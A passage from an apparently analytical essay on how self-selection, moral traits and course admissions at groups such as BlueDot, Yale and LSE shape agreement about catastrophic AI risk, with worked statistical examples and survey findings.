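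### Whether the people who stay judge better

The worked example treats p as a taste for certain arguments, but p might partly measure skill. If the case for catastrophic risk is sound and difficult, the people who follow it to the end may be those who understand it best, and their agreement would deserve more weight than a random audience's.

Suppose half of 1,000 people are careful and half are credulous. Careful people accept a sound round 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. Credulous people accept every round 90% of the time. If the case is sound, 387 people reach round ten, half of them careful, and 90% accept that round. If the case is unsound, about 194 people reach round ten, almost all of them credulous, and again 90% accept it. Someone who knows only that the well-read agree can't tell whether the case is sound. She would have to find out who left, and in particular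 whether people with good judgement on other subjects left sooner than the rest.

Noosphere89 argues that when ability is very unequal, it is especially hard to tell whether a small group with an extreme view is ahead of its time or the product of a filter. A few exceptional people may see something before the evidence is clear enough for everyone else. An interview he quotes gives some reason to doubt that exceptional ability explains the extreme views in AI safety. The speaker says that machine learning rewards ability but has relied heavily on experiments and engineering. He expects success in it to depend less on raw cognitive ability than success in theoretical physics or pure mathematics does. In such a field, outsiders have more chances to check a claim without matching the ability of the people who made it.

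### The same filter among sceptics

Sceptics can go through the same process. Someone who enjoys one essay debunking AI risk will probably read another, while a reader who finds it glib may stop. Under the same assumptions as before, 91% of the readers left after ten rounds of debunking would agree that the danger is a fantasy. The readers who stayed would also be sure that worried people had never engaged with the objections.

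Mainstream machine learning also loses some of its worried members to AI safety. Suppose 400 of 1,000 researchers are worried about catastrophe and 100 of those 400 leave to work on preventing it. The worried share of those who remain falls from 40% to 33%, although nobody has changed their mind. Field's survey suggests that many who stay also won't have heard the later arguments.

Machine learning probably selects less strongly for beliefs about AI risk than AI safety does, because people can become machine-learning researchers without repeatedly rejecting the case for catastrophe. Most enter because they like the work or want the salary. Their opinions on AI risk may be less informed than those of AI safety researchers but also less affected by selection. Averaging the two groups' estimates would correct neither problem.

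### What agreement among well-read people shows

Suppose someone learns that 91% of the people who know the arguments for catastrophic risk accept them. She should ask how likely that figure would be if the arguments were bad. In the first worked model, it would be just as likely as if they were good, so L is 1 and the figure alone gives her no reason to change her estimate. Real groups contain some doubters who stayed and some members whose judgement improved with study, so their agreement is usually some evidence for the arguments. It is stronger evidence if people had other reasons to stay, such as a degree requirement, or if estimates rose among everyone who enrolled, including dropouts.

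Selection reduces the weight that agreement itself deserves as evidence, but the model doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Nearly all biologists accept evolution, and people who reject it seldom take a doctorate in biology, but the fossil and genetic evidence would be just as strong if biologists were a random sample of the public. If a reader raised her estimate from 5% to 15% because so many well-read people were worried, she should move back towards 5% when she learns how the group formed, but she has no reason to go below it.

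If she raised her estimate because she had checked the arguments herself, how other people were selected matters less, but she should consider how she was selected. A person who has accepted the arguments in ten rounds in a row may have heard good arguments, or she may accept arguments of this kind easily. In the first worked model, where the quality of the arguments makes no difference, the average p of people with her record is 11/12.

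## Psychological traits that predict concern about existential risk and commitment to effective altruism

In the model above, some people accept nearly every round of argument and others accept almost none. Psychologists have looked for traits that distinguish the two groups. Most of their studies concern effective altruism or human extinction in general rather than AI, and measure reactions to a page or so of text. They are therefore better evidence about first impressions than about careers.

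### Caring about strangers and caring about effectiveness

In *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA*, Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis (2022) surveyed students at New York University (NYU) using a questionnaire from a series of ten earlier studies. It measures two moral traits on scales from 1 to 7.

Expansive altruism is the willingness to spend one's own time or money helping others, even distant people for whom one feels no particular emotion. One item is that "the suffering of all beings matters roughly the same", whatever their species, and another is that the respondent would make significant sacrifices for people they will never meet. Effectiveness-focus is the willingness to choose whatever does the most good, even when that is uncomfortable. A typical item is that "helping one person is less valuable than helping two people to the same extent".

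In one of the earlier studies, 259 American adults read a short summary of effective altruism and gave their opinion of it. The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with their opinions. A correlation of 0.3 means that someone one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average on one measure tends to be 0.3 standard deviations above average on the other.

| Response to the summary | Expansive altruism | Effectiveness-focus |
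|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideas | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Interest in learning more | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Would consider donating 10% of income | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Open to changing career | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Effectiveness-focus better predicted whether people agreed with effective altruism, while expansive altruism better predicted whether they said they would act on it. These correlations are probably too high, because the researchers dropped items that didn't predict interest in effective altruism. In addition, one of the remaining expansive altruism items is about willingness to change career to help people in need, and people who agree with it will naturally say they are open to changing career.

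The two traits correlate only weakly (0.23), so few people score high on both. Of 534 American adults, 14% averaged at least 5 on each scale, compared with 81% of 226 effective altruists recruited through social media. Effective altruists who prioritized the long-term future scored higher on expansive altruism than those who prioritized global poverty (5.9 against 5.3). *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* also describes longtermists as unusually high in expansive altruism.

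The effective altruists took the test after joining a movement that teaches these values, so this gap between them and the public may reflect that teaching rather than self-selection. One of them, commenting on the results, agreed with the items but wasn't sure they had agreed before getting involved.

A filter on both traits would also change the demographics of entrants. Women scored slightly higher on expansive altruism and men on effectiveness-focus. Men made up 54% of the American sample but 73% of those who averaged at least 5 on both scales. The effective altruists were 63% men, with an average age of 29. Ordinary empathy seems to matter less. *Personality traits associated with being involved in EA*, a forum discussion, mentions that the movement's 2018 survey measured empathic concern and "nothing jumped out", though respondents scored extremely high on enjoyment of hard thinking.

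### What NYU students thought

Caviola and colleagues analysed answers from 938 students surveyed in April 2022. Only 7.4% could explain what effective altruism was. After reading a one-page introduction, a quarter rated their agreement with it at 6 or 7 out of 7. The researchers classed 83 students (8.8%) as especially sympathetic because they scored at least 5 on both moral traits, on agreement and on interest in learning more. Only 12 of the 83 had clearly known what effective altruism was before the survey. The movement may not have reached the others, or they may have been less curious or less inclined to act than people who find it themselves.

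Support for effective altruism only weakly predicted whether students found AI risk plausible. The students read that some experts consider uncontrolled AI the biggest extinction risk, and rated this argument's plausibility at 3.9 out of 7 on average. Agreement with effective altruism correlated at 0.35 with agreement that existential risk matters, but at only 0.15 with finding the AI argument plausible. Students with higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, found the AI argument slightly less plausible (−0.13), and religious students found it slightly more plausible (0.15). AI safety was the least popular of the careers on offer. The students answered before ChatGPT was released, so students today might answer differently.

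The survey also tested whether students who favor expected-value reasoning are more likely to hold these views. Students made three hypothetical choices, such as one between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a 50% chance of saving 10,000. Those who preferred the gambles were no more likely to agree with effective altruism or to take existential risk seriously. Calculations like Bea's, which justified working on a 2% risk, may therefore explain little of why people are first drawn to these ideas. But three choices are a crude test, and a 50% chance is very different from Bea's one in ten million chance of making the difference.

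Few of the students who expressed interest acted on it. Some 43% of the students could imagine changing career to do the most good, and 27% said they would like a newsletter. Of the roughly 250 who wanted the newsletter, 22 clicked the link to the website where they could sign up, and the organisation behind it recorded two new subscribers with NYU addresses. A trait that predicts how people rate an introductory text may therefore be poor at predicting who joins a reading group, and worse at predicting who takes a job years later. The researchers also warned that the answers depend on how the text describes effective altruism, and their text included no criticism of it.

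### How bad extinction would be, and how likely it is

People who care about strangers may still not find human extinction uniquely bad. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether people do, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. Those who did then judged whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying. Anyone who chooses the second difference finds extinction uniquely bad, presumably because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would end the human future.

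Among the participants, 23% of the British, 19% of the Americans and 37% of the Oxford students found extinction uniquely bad. The figure was 86% among people who named existential risk as their most important cause, though there were only 28 of them. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key motive for people who devote themselves to preventing extinction.

The researchers' own experiments show that this judgement is also easy to change. When they reminded British participants to consider the long-term consequences, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50%. When participants were told that humanity would have a future without war or sadness if it survived, the share rose to 77%. A reading group that assigned Parfit might therefore create much of the difference between its members and the public by persuading its members, though the effect might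 not last.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) also asked participants how likely human extinction is. The median estimate for extinction from any cause within about a century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants. They cite a survey of 80 extinction-risk experts whose median estimate was 6%, close to the American figure.

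The public differed more over what such a number implies. When asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, the median American said 30%. This threshold is similar to a measure of willingness to act, but it concerns a government's priorities rather than one person's career. In another sample, Americans ranked reducing extinction risk sixth out of eight issues, just behind law and order.

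Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment, participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people, which made the stakes of extinction more obvious. The median probability they required fell from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over issues such as healthcare and education. In another experiment, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value also left priorities unchanged. Those who took the lesson put the risk of extinction at 5%, compared with 12% for those who didn't, so it may have made them less worried.

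Many NYU students also thought the risk was high but did not prioritize reducing it. After reading that some experts put the total risk this century at one in six, 482 students gave extinction a chance of at least 10%. Nearly half of them did not consider reducing the risk a global priority. If these students don't join an AI safety group, a low risk estimate is probably not the reason.

Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed. If so, groups with committed members mostly attracted people who were already inclined to commit. But the effect of a 15-minute lesson is weak evidence about what two months of discussion with friends can change.

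### Who worries about AI

People who are uneasy about AI are often unlike effective altruists. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) summarises earlier surveys in which older people, people with less education and political conservatives were more apprehensive about AI. Effective altruists are mostly young and highly educated, and the NYU students most sympathetic to effective altruism leaned liberal. A programme that recruited from everyone who disliked AI would attract a very different group from the one now in the field.

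Personality has some connection with attitudes to AI risk. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports on a study of 402 American adults by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. Neurotic and lonely people took a less favourable view of AI's large-scale effects, while agreeable people and those familiar with technology took a more favourable one. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". The researchers called such views p(doom), but they measured agreement with statements and did not ask for a probability. They collected the answers in June 2023, and opinions about AI may have changed since then. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports that less extraverted women were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity.

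Beliefs about how AI works also predict how threatening people find it. *Suspicious of AI?* found that people who thought AI was more autonomous saw it as a greater threat to society (0.28), but people who thought it was more intelligent did not (0.05). Two people could therefore care equally about strangers and still disagree about the danger because they disagree about how independently AI systems act.

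Other people expect disaster in general. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a survey of 1,409 Americans, nearly a third of whom believed that the world would end in their lifetime. People who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw greater danger from global risks, including technological ones, and supported more extreme action against them. People who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention. Someone who already expects the end of the world may accept the case for AI catastrophe because its conclusion is familiar, rather than because they are open to new ideas.

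Much filtering by belief can happen before an event begins, through who chooses to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports anonymous polls from 89 people at a public lecture at Harvard. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI was 50.5% before the lecture and 56.9% afterwards. The American adults surveyed by Coleman and colleagues gave average estimates between 15% and 20% for extinction from any cause. The questions differ, and people may have become more worried since those surveys, but the initial gap between the audience and the public was probably much larger than the lecture's effect.

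### Openness to experience and openness to the arguments

Openness to experience is one of the "Big Five" personality traits. People who score high on it tend to be curious and imaginative, and to enjoy art and unfamiliar ideas. The trait is separate from willingness to change one's mind in response to arguments or evidence. Someone who prefers routine may revise an estimate promptly when a new finding comes out, while someone who loves experimental theatre and strange hypotheses may never change their mind about anything important.

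Openness to experience has no consistent relationship even with general attitudes to AI. In *GAAIS-J*, a Japanese study, people who scored high on openness had fewer negative attitudes (−0.19). In *Relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality traits*, a study of 253 Chinese medical students, high scorers had more negative attitudes (0.25) but also more positive ones (0.37). Neuroticism went with more negative attitudes in the Japanese study and fewer in the Chinese one. A recruiter could learn something from either study about which opinions curious people hold, but nothing about how well those people respond to evidence.

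Psychologists use a measure called actively open-minded thinking, which covers willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs. *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports on a study of people who had promised that share to effective charities. They scored higher on this measure than controls from the same countries, according to the study's abstract, which appears in *Other data*, a collection of research on donors.

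But open-mindedness may have little effect on how people first respond to the ideas. Among 96 undergraduates recruited through NYU's business school for the earlier studies, actively open-minded thinking correlated at only 0.10 with agreement with effective altruism. With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. The researchers suggested that open-mindedness might matter more once people engage with the ideas in depth. If so, a reading group would lose its less open-minded members in the weeks after the first meeting rather than at the meeting itself.

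These scores are all self-reports, and few people describe themselves as closed-minded. An applicant who wanted a place on a programme could easily give the answers the selectors were looking for. A proper test would give people evidence both for and against catastrophe and record how much their risk estimates changed, but none of these studies did that.

### How a moral filter changes the average risk estimate

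Suppose 1,000 students apply to a programme that admits people who care a lot about distant strangers. The programme doesn't ask about AI. Half of the applicants care enough to get in. Half of the applicants also put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 20%, and the rest put it at 2%, so the average is 11%. How the filter changes that average depends on whether the students who care enough to get in are also the ones who put the risk at 20%.

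| Correlation between caring and the risk estimate | Admitted at 20% | Admitted at 2% | Average among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 250 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 325 | 175 | 13.7% |
| −0.3 | 175 | 325 | 8.3% |

If the moral trait and the risk estimates are independent, selecting students for the trait leaves the average estimate at 11%. If the relationship is linear, selection changes the average by r × d × s, where r is the correlation, d is how many standard deviations the admitted students are above average on the trait, and s is the standard deviation of the risk estimates. In this example d is 1 and s is 9 percentage points, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 2.7 points.

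A stricter filter has a larger effect. If caring followed a bell curve and the programme took only the top tenth, d would be about 1.75 and the average would rise to 15.7%. But if r is zero, the average doesn't move however strict the filter is.

Among NYU students, expansive altruism correlated at 0.28 with agreement with the argument about existential risk. That argument combined a factual claim, that the risk is high, with a moral claim, that reducing it should be a priority. Altruistic students may have been agreeing with the moral claim, so the correlation between expansive altruism and believing that the risk is high is hard to estimate.

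The rating of the AI argument's plausibility is closer to a belief about facts, and its correlation with being one of the 83 especially sympathetic students was only 0.08. For a group that small, d is about 3.2, so its members rated the argument about a quarter of a standard deviation above average. If their risk estimates were also about a quarter of a standard deviation above average, selecting only such students would raise the average in the example from 11% to 13.3%.

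Some moral views could even correlate negatively with estimates of risk. In the first study by Schubert and colleagues, participants who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse (0.51). If optimists also think catastrophe is less likely, a programme that selected people who found extinction especially bad would lower the average risk estimate among its entrants.

Self-selection probably depends on more than moral traits. Suppose that half of 1,000 students care a lot about strangers, and that in both halves, 250 students put the risk from AI at 20% and 250 put it at 2%. If everyone applies who either cares a lot or puts the risk at 20%, there are 750 applicants, and their average estimate is 14%. The applicants who care a lot average 11%, while the others are all at 20%, so in a survey of applicants, caring about strangers would appear to make people less worried about AI. If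 students apply only when they both care a lot and put the risk at 20%, all 250 applicants are at 20%, although the two traits are unrelated among students as a whole.

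## Reading groups and introductory courses

People have to hear about a reading group or course and decide to apply before an organiser can accept or reject them. Organisers have published a fair amount about applicants, including three attempts to check whether application scores predict how participants turn out.

### How people hear about the courses

BlueDot Impact asks applicants where they heard about it. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Adam Jones (2024) analysed the answers for a course on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Someone had recommended the course to about half the applicants. Among accepted participants, 20% came through the effective altruism community and 15% through 80,000 Hours.

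BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who came from LessWrong and 58% of those from 80,000 Hours, but only 14% of those from LinkedIn adverts. At these rates, if equal numbers had applied from LessWrong and LinkedIn, 82% of those accepted would have come from LessWrong. Assessors ignored the source unless applicants mentioned it in their main answers. Jones suspects that they favoured applicants from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours because these were more likely to be "aligned with our framing of working on AI safety" and to have thought about how they could contribute. Assessors can therefore favour people who already think like the field without asking them what they believe.

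These applicants may also have been better prepared. Thirty percent of the participants from LessWrong submitted a high-quality project, compared with none from LinkedIn. But BlueDot accepted few people from LinkedIn, and its standard for a high-quality project included direct relevance to AI safety. Someone who didn't share BlueDot's framing could do badly on the project for the same reason they were nearly rejected.

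Many reading groups borrow their syllabus from a course. On its page for the 2024 AI Safety Fundamentals *AI Alignment Course*, BlueDot invited friends, workplaces and student societies to run their own versions. In *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, Dillan advertised two independent online groups on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked applicants about their background and why they were interested. Joining a group takes little effort. The *Course Intake Form* for an in-person group takes about 15 minutes to complete, while yeedrag spent 22 hours on an application to MATS.

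The people who run the groups are less likely to be undecided. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, an 80,000 Hours career guide for people who want to recruit and train others, calls dedication to the cause critical because deeply committed people find it easier to inspire others. This advice would steer an organiser with doubts towards another job, even though she might keep more doubters in the group.

### Whom the courses accept

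BlueDot used to take most people who applied. For its 2022 alignment course it received 450 applications and made 342 offers, according to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. By April 2026 it was rejecting more than half of the applicants to its main introductory course, AGI Strategy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

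BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* lists the current criteria for the course. BlueDot wants people who are already taking steps such as applying for jobs, writing, or talking to people in the field, and who have a more specific plan than "apply for fellowships". It asks applicants to consider whether they are focused on the most advanced AI, why they want the course now, and whether they will act on it within six months. It refers people interested in algorithmic bias to other courses, and tells anyone who hasn't started thinking seriously about the risks to take a two-hour online course first.

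These criteria are closest to willingness to act, and none of them requires a particular risk estimate. Callum, who puts the risk at 60% and never weighs objections, would look ideal because he has already turned down a better-paid job. Bea, who puts it at 2%, would do equally well. Ruth, who puts it at 0.5%, might not apply. The page for BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* is written for readers who "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan" and want to change that, so she could reasonably conclude that the course is for someone else. Because BlueDot publishes whom it wants, some of its screening happens through self-selection.

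The effective altruism group at Yale once adopted a simpler rule for its introductory fellowship, a programme of readings and discussions. According to McCurdy and Woodside, who analysed its admissions, the group planned to accept everyone who finished the application, came to the interview and could commit the time, unless they said things that directly contradicted effective altruism. The organisers took such remarks as a sign that a person would "definitely not be receptive". That exception is a weak screen on belief. It also treats disagreement as evidence of a closed mind, so it could exclude an applicant who would have changed her mind during the programme.

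### Yale's test of its interview scores

Yale's group adopted the rule because its old system didn't seem to work. The group had been one of the few to recommend choosing fellows carefully, until its organisers noticed that some people who had barely got in became extremely engaged.

Under the old system, interviewers gave each applicant 1 to 5 points on each of six criteria, and the group admitted roughly the 15 people with the highest totals. McCurdy and Woodside later ranked the fellows in each round by how engaged they became. Fellows who became the group's president ranked highest, followed by those who joined its executive team. Those who led discussions or attended events ranked lower, and those who dropped out and never came back ranked last.

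They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Round | People interviewed | Rho among those admitted | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
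| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

Each interval is so wide that we can learn very little from a single round. Across all four rounds, the correlation averages about −0.05, and with roughly 60 fellows in total, a true correlation above 0.25 among the people admitted would be surprising.

One commenter guessed that the figures were low because applicants who already knew a lot about effective altruism may have lost points on a criterion about experience, although they were especially likely to get involved. Engagement with the Yale group is also an imperfect measure of what the organisers wanted, because a fellow who disliked the group's social life but changed career because of the readings would rank near the bottom.

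### Range restriction

A more general problem is that the group could compare only people who had already scored well. Range restriction is the distortion of a correlation measured only among people who have passed a selection. Suppose a group ranks eight applicants by interview, admits all of them, and later ranks them by engagement, with 8 as the highest rank in both cases.

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
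|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Engagement rank | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

If there are no ties, rho is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of people and D is the sum of the squared differences between each person's two ranks. Here n is 8 and D is 20, so rho is 1 − 120/504, or 0.76. The interview was very useful, since the four people ranked highest in it all became more engaged than any of the other four.

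If the group had admitted only E, F, G and H, their interview ranks among themselves would be 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their engagement ranks would be 2, 4, 1 and 3. D, the sum of the squared rank differences, would be 10, so rho would be 1 − 60/60 = 0. The same interview scores would then seem useless for predicting engagement, because the group would have no engagement data for the other four applicants.

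Another commenter compared Yale's result to the NBA, the top American basketball league, where height has little correlation with players' pay even though teams are right to prefer tall players. McCurdy and Woodside replied that in the two spring rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, so the range was not very restricted. They also said they couldn't simply measure engagement among the people they had rejected, because rejection itself may have put people off. They knew of only about three who had ever become involved, all of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship.

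Yale admitted about half of the people it interviewed across the four rounds. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.4 among all interviewees shrinks to about 0.25 among the top half, roughly the highest value consistent with Yale's results. A correlation of 0.2 would shrink to 0.12, well below that limit. The interviews may therefore have been modestly useful, although the organisers had no evidence that they were worth the time.

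The range of applicants had also narrowed before the interviews, because applicants had to fill in a form, do some reading, arrange an interview and turn up. McCurdy and Woodside thought their interview scores did little to narrow the field further after these steps. They thought scores might work better for a group that interviewed everyone who left an email address.

### The London School of Economics

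After reading about Yale, the effective altruism group at the London School of Economics (LSE) tested its own application scores. It had too many applicants to interview individually and rejected about 60% of them. Readers scored the written applications for altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness, commitment and understanding of effective altruism.

For the interview, four to six applicants met online while an organiser listened. They discussed an article on a subject such as moral uncertainty and estimated the number of piano tuners in London. They also debated trade-offs such as whether to remove 100 tonnes of carbon from the atmosphere or save a child from malaria.

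The group then measured how well fellows contributed to discussions and how engaged they were with its other activities during the term. The table shows the change in each outcome, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation rise in the score.

| Score | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Overall performance | about 0.6 |
| Total | Quality of discussion | 0.72 |
| Interview, with written score held fixed | Quality of discussion | 0.74 |
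| Total | Engagement | none detected |
| Interview, with written score held fixed | Engagement | about 1 |
| Written, with interview score held fixed | Engagement | about −1 |

The total score didn't predict how engaged people became because higher interview scores were associated with more engagement and higher written application scores with less. Within the written score, altruism and prior understanding were associated with more engagement, while open-mindedness and commitment were associated with less.

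If the result for open-mindedness were reliable, it would mean that a group loses the people most willing to change their minds. The LSE organiser who ran the analysis speculated that open-minded people prefer to read widely rather than go "all-in" on one group's events, and that committed people spent their spare time on the optional readings. But the group had measured open-mindedness by asking applicants to describe a time when evidence changed their mind. A good answer takes self-knowledge, a memory for anecdotes and some idea of what the reader wants to hear. One commenter suggested that the open-mindedness and commitment scores might have measured how readily people give in to social pressure.

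The organiser thought the small sample was the most likely explanation, and the size of the effects supports this. Large effects in opposite directions often appear when an analyst fits a model with several related scores to data from only a few people. The total score explained about 35% of the variation in overall performance, and splitting it into its six parts raised this to 69%, but some of that is chance. With 20 fellows, for example, six columns of random numbers would explain about 32% on average.

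The group also asked whether admission itself made people more engaged. Admitted applicants were 35% more likely than rejected ones to take part in its activities, but the difference disappeared when the group controlled for their scores. That would make sense if keen people scored well and would have joined in anyway. But because the group had admitted people by score, it had few admitted and rejected applicants with similar scores to compare. It also didn't follow anyone beyond the term.

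### BlueDot's test

BlueDot had far more participants than either university group. In his review of the March 2024 course, Jones compared applicants whom assessors had rated "strong yes" with everyone else they had accepted. Discussion leaders singled out 11% of the "strong yes" group as especially promising, compared with 5% of the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04). But the ratings didn't predict who would do good work or attend regularly. In the "strong yes" group, 14% produced high-quality projects and 28% missed at most one session, compared with 12% and 30% of the others.

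Jones also noted that applicants rated "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its strong participants, and took this as some sign that the ratings worked. The comparison is partly circular, because he counted everyone rated "strong yes" as a strong participant, whatever they went on to do, which automatically lowers the share of people with any other rating. When he looked up a few rejected applicants, he concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them, because they now seemed to be working in AI safety or seriously trying to.

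Evidence from the LSE discussions and BlueDot's discussion leaders suggests that application scores predict how someone comes across in a discussion about AI safety or effective altruism better than they predict attendance or project work. Selecting for discussion skill would be reasonable, but applicants may also impress discussion leaders by sharing their assumptions, and neither test can distinguish between the two.

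### What participants read

BlueDot's 2024 alignment course had eight weeks of readings and discussions, followed by a four-week project. BlueDot described it as a chance to "engage with, evaluate and debate" the main ideas, and told applicants that it focused primarily on catastrophic risks.

AGI Strategy, which replaced it as the usual starting point, takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. Each of its five units has three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour discussion with about eight people. The current outline begins with the race to build AGI and includes an item on responding to the Hugging Face incident. The third unit covers loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, and ends by bringing the arguments together. The fourth is about strategy, and its last two items are "Examining the objections" and "Your assessment of the situation". In the fifth, participants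 choose a focus and make a plan.

Participants therefore have a session on objections before they have to decide anything, which is better than having none. But the session comes late, and its title doesn't make clear whether the objections are to the danger itself or only to the strategies for dealing with it. Some of the people who found the case weak may have left by the fourth week of a part-time course, so those who discuss the objections would be the people least likely to hold them. Moving the session to the second week would take no extra time and would reach more doubters.

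An earlier version of the same course, also called *AGI Strategy*, asked participants to rank several threats and then study one of four: concentration of power, gradual disempowerment of humanity, catastrophic pandemics or the collapse of critical infrastructure. A participant could debate these choices and learn a lot without asking whether all four threats are unlikely.

The course page also quotes four prominent people. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, warns against underestimating the threats from AI, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, mentions the danger of losing control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicts that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027. The investor David Sacks, who became the White House's AI adviser, calls AGI a "potential successor species". None of the quotations suggests that the danger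 is exaggerated, although many well-known researchers think it is.

BlueDot's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, which reviews the next round, shows its internal standards more clearly. In it, Jones listed participants "failing to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks" among the course's common failures. He also agreed with some discussion leaders who had complained that the course didn't make its focus on such risks clear enough. Teachers are right to worry when students don't understand the material, but a student who understands the case and rejects it can look much like one who never grasped it, and a course that tries to reduce the number of both will end up with more agreement.

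### Who finishes

In the June 2024 round, 67% of participants attended the eighth session, compared with 71% in March. Fewer participants completed a project, though the share rose from 17% in early 2023 to 36% in March 2024 and 50% in June 2024, after BlueDot introduced templates, weekly goals and more stable groups. BlueDot gave certificates only to people who attended at least six sessions and submitted a project.

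Some people probably left for reasons unrelated to AI risk. In the March round, professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average and undergraduates 5.9. Jones offers three possible explanations: undergraduates have less regular timetables, professionals are more practised at keeping appointments, and professionals who choose an online course may be more serious than the average undergraduate. But timetables can't easily explain why 33% of people from LinkedIn dropped out, compared with 17% overall and 7% of those who found the course through a search engine. Some may have expected a different course, and BlueDot didn't publish the views on AI risk of those who left.

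Dropping out of a course can also affect a person's chances of getting into later programs. ML4Good (2026), which runs bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, looks for applicants who have taken a first step, such as completing a BlueDot course or attending a university group's events. If doubters leave courses early, a bootcamp that uses this criterion will admit fewer of them, even if its selectors would welcome them.

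### Careers before and after a course

BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 alignment course is the most detailed published account of what participants did next. When the course began, 18 of the 342 people offered places were working on AI safety. Two years later, BlueDot counted 123 working on it roughly full time, based on a survey and a search of online profiles.

Of the 105 new entrants, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted a career in AI safety. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. For the 85, it claims only that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them.

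By BlueDot's own account, the course changed the direction of about a fifth of the new entrants, and the other four fifths had already chosen theirs. The true effect could be smaller, since a student with no plan in January 2022 may well have formed one over the next two years anyway, as ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. It could also be larger, because some of the 85 might have given up without the course. BlueDot also didn't say how many of the 342 wanted to enter the field at the start. If four fifths of them did, then participants with no interest were as likely to end up in AI safety as those who had planned to, which would be strong evidence that the course persuaded people.

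A comparison group would help settle this. BlueDot could have looked up the 108 applicants who got no offer, although they probably had weaker applications. It would be better for a course with more suitable applicants than places to choose at random who starts now and who waits a few months, then survey both groups before the second one begins. Yale's organisers already planned to guarantee overflow applicants a later place, but they used year of study to decide who waited.

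Surveys taken only at the end of a course are easier to run but harder to interpret. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that most of 61 participants in one of BlueDot's early courses planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next. This is weak evidence of the course's effect unless we know how many had the same plan when they enrolled. None of these follow-ups recorded participants' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, either before or after the course.

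### The community around the courses

Newcomers also learn from forums, career advisers and friends. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, begins with an imaginary undergraduate who joins a student group, reads the book *Superintelligence* and discovers online forums about AI and the future of humanity. She decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models. In her spare time, she reads safety papers posted on the same forums.

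Ahmed and colleagues call the people in these overlapping groups an epistemic community, a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They argue that the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other. Forums and career advice bring people in, and some of them later write the forecasts and papers that newcomers read. According to the announcement of Ahmed's talk on the research at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, members now work throughout industry, academia and policy organisations, which gives the community a lasting influence on public debate about AI.

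This is a plausible description of how agreement persists, but every research field trains newcomers on texts by its existing members. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out parallel communities, such as researchers in AI ethics, so their study can't show that AI safety reinforces its own views more than those communities do. It also doesn't show that the student in their example was wrong to be convinced.

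The more specific worry is that much of this happens outside universities. Transformer suggests that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, researchers worried about existential risk shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. One such strength is that students on a degree course have to keep coming. Someone who finds the third session unconvincing can drop out of a voluntary reading group, but a degree student still has an exam to pass, so she hears the rest and can argue with it.

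### How much filtering happens before screening

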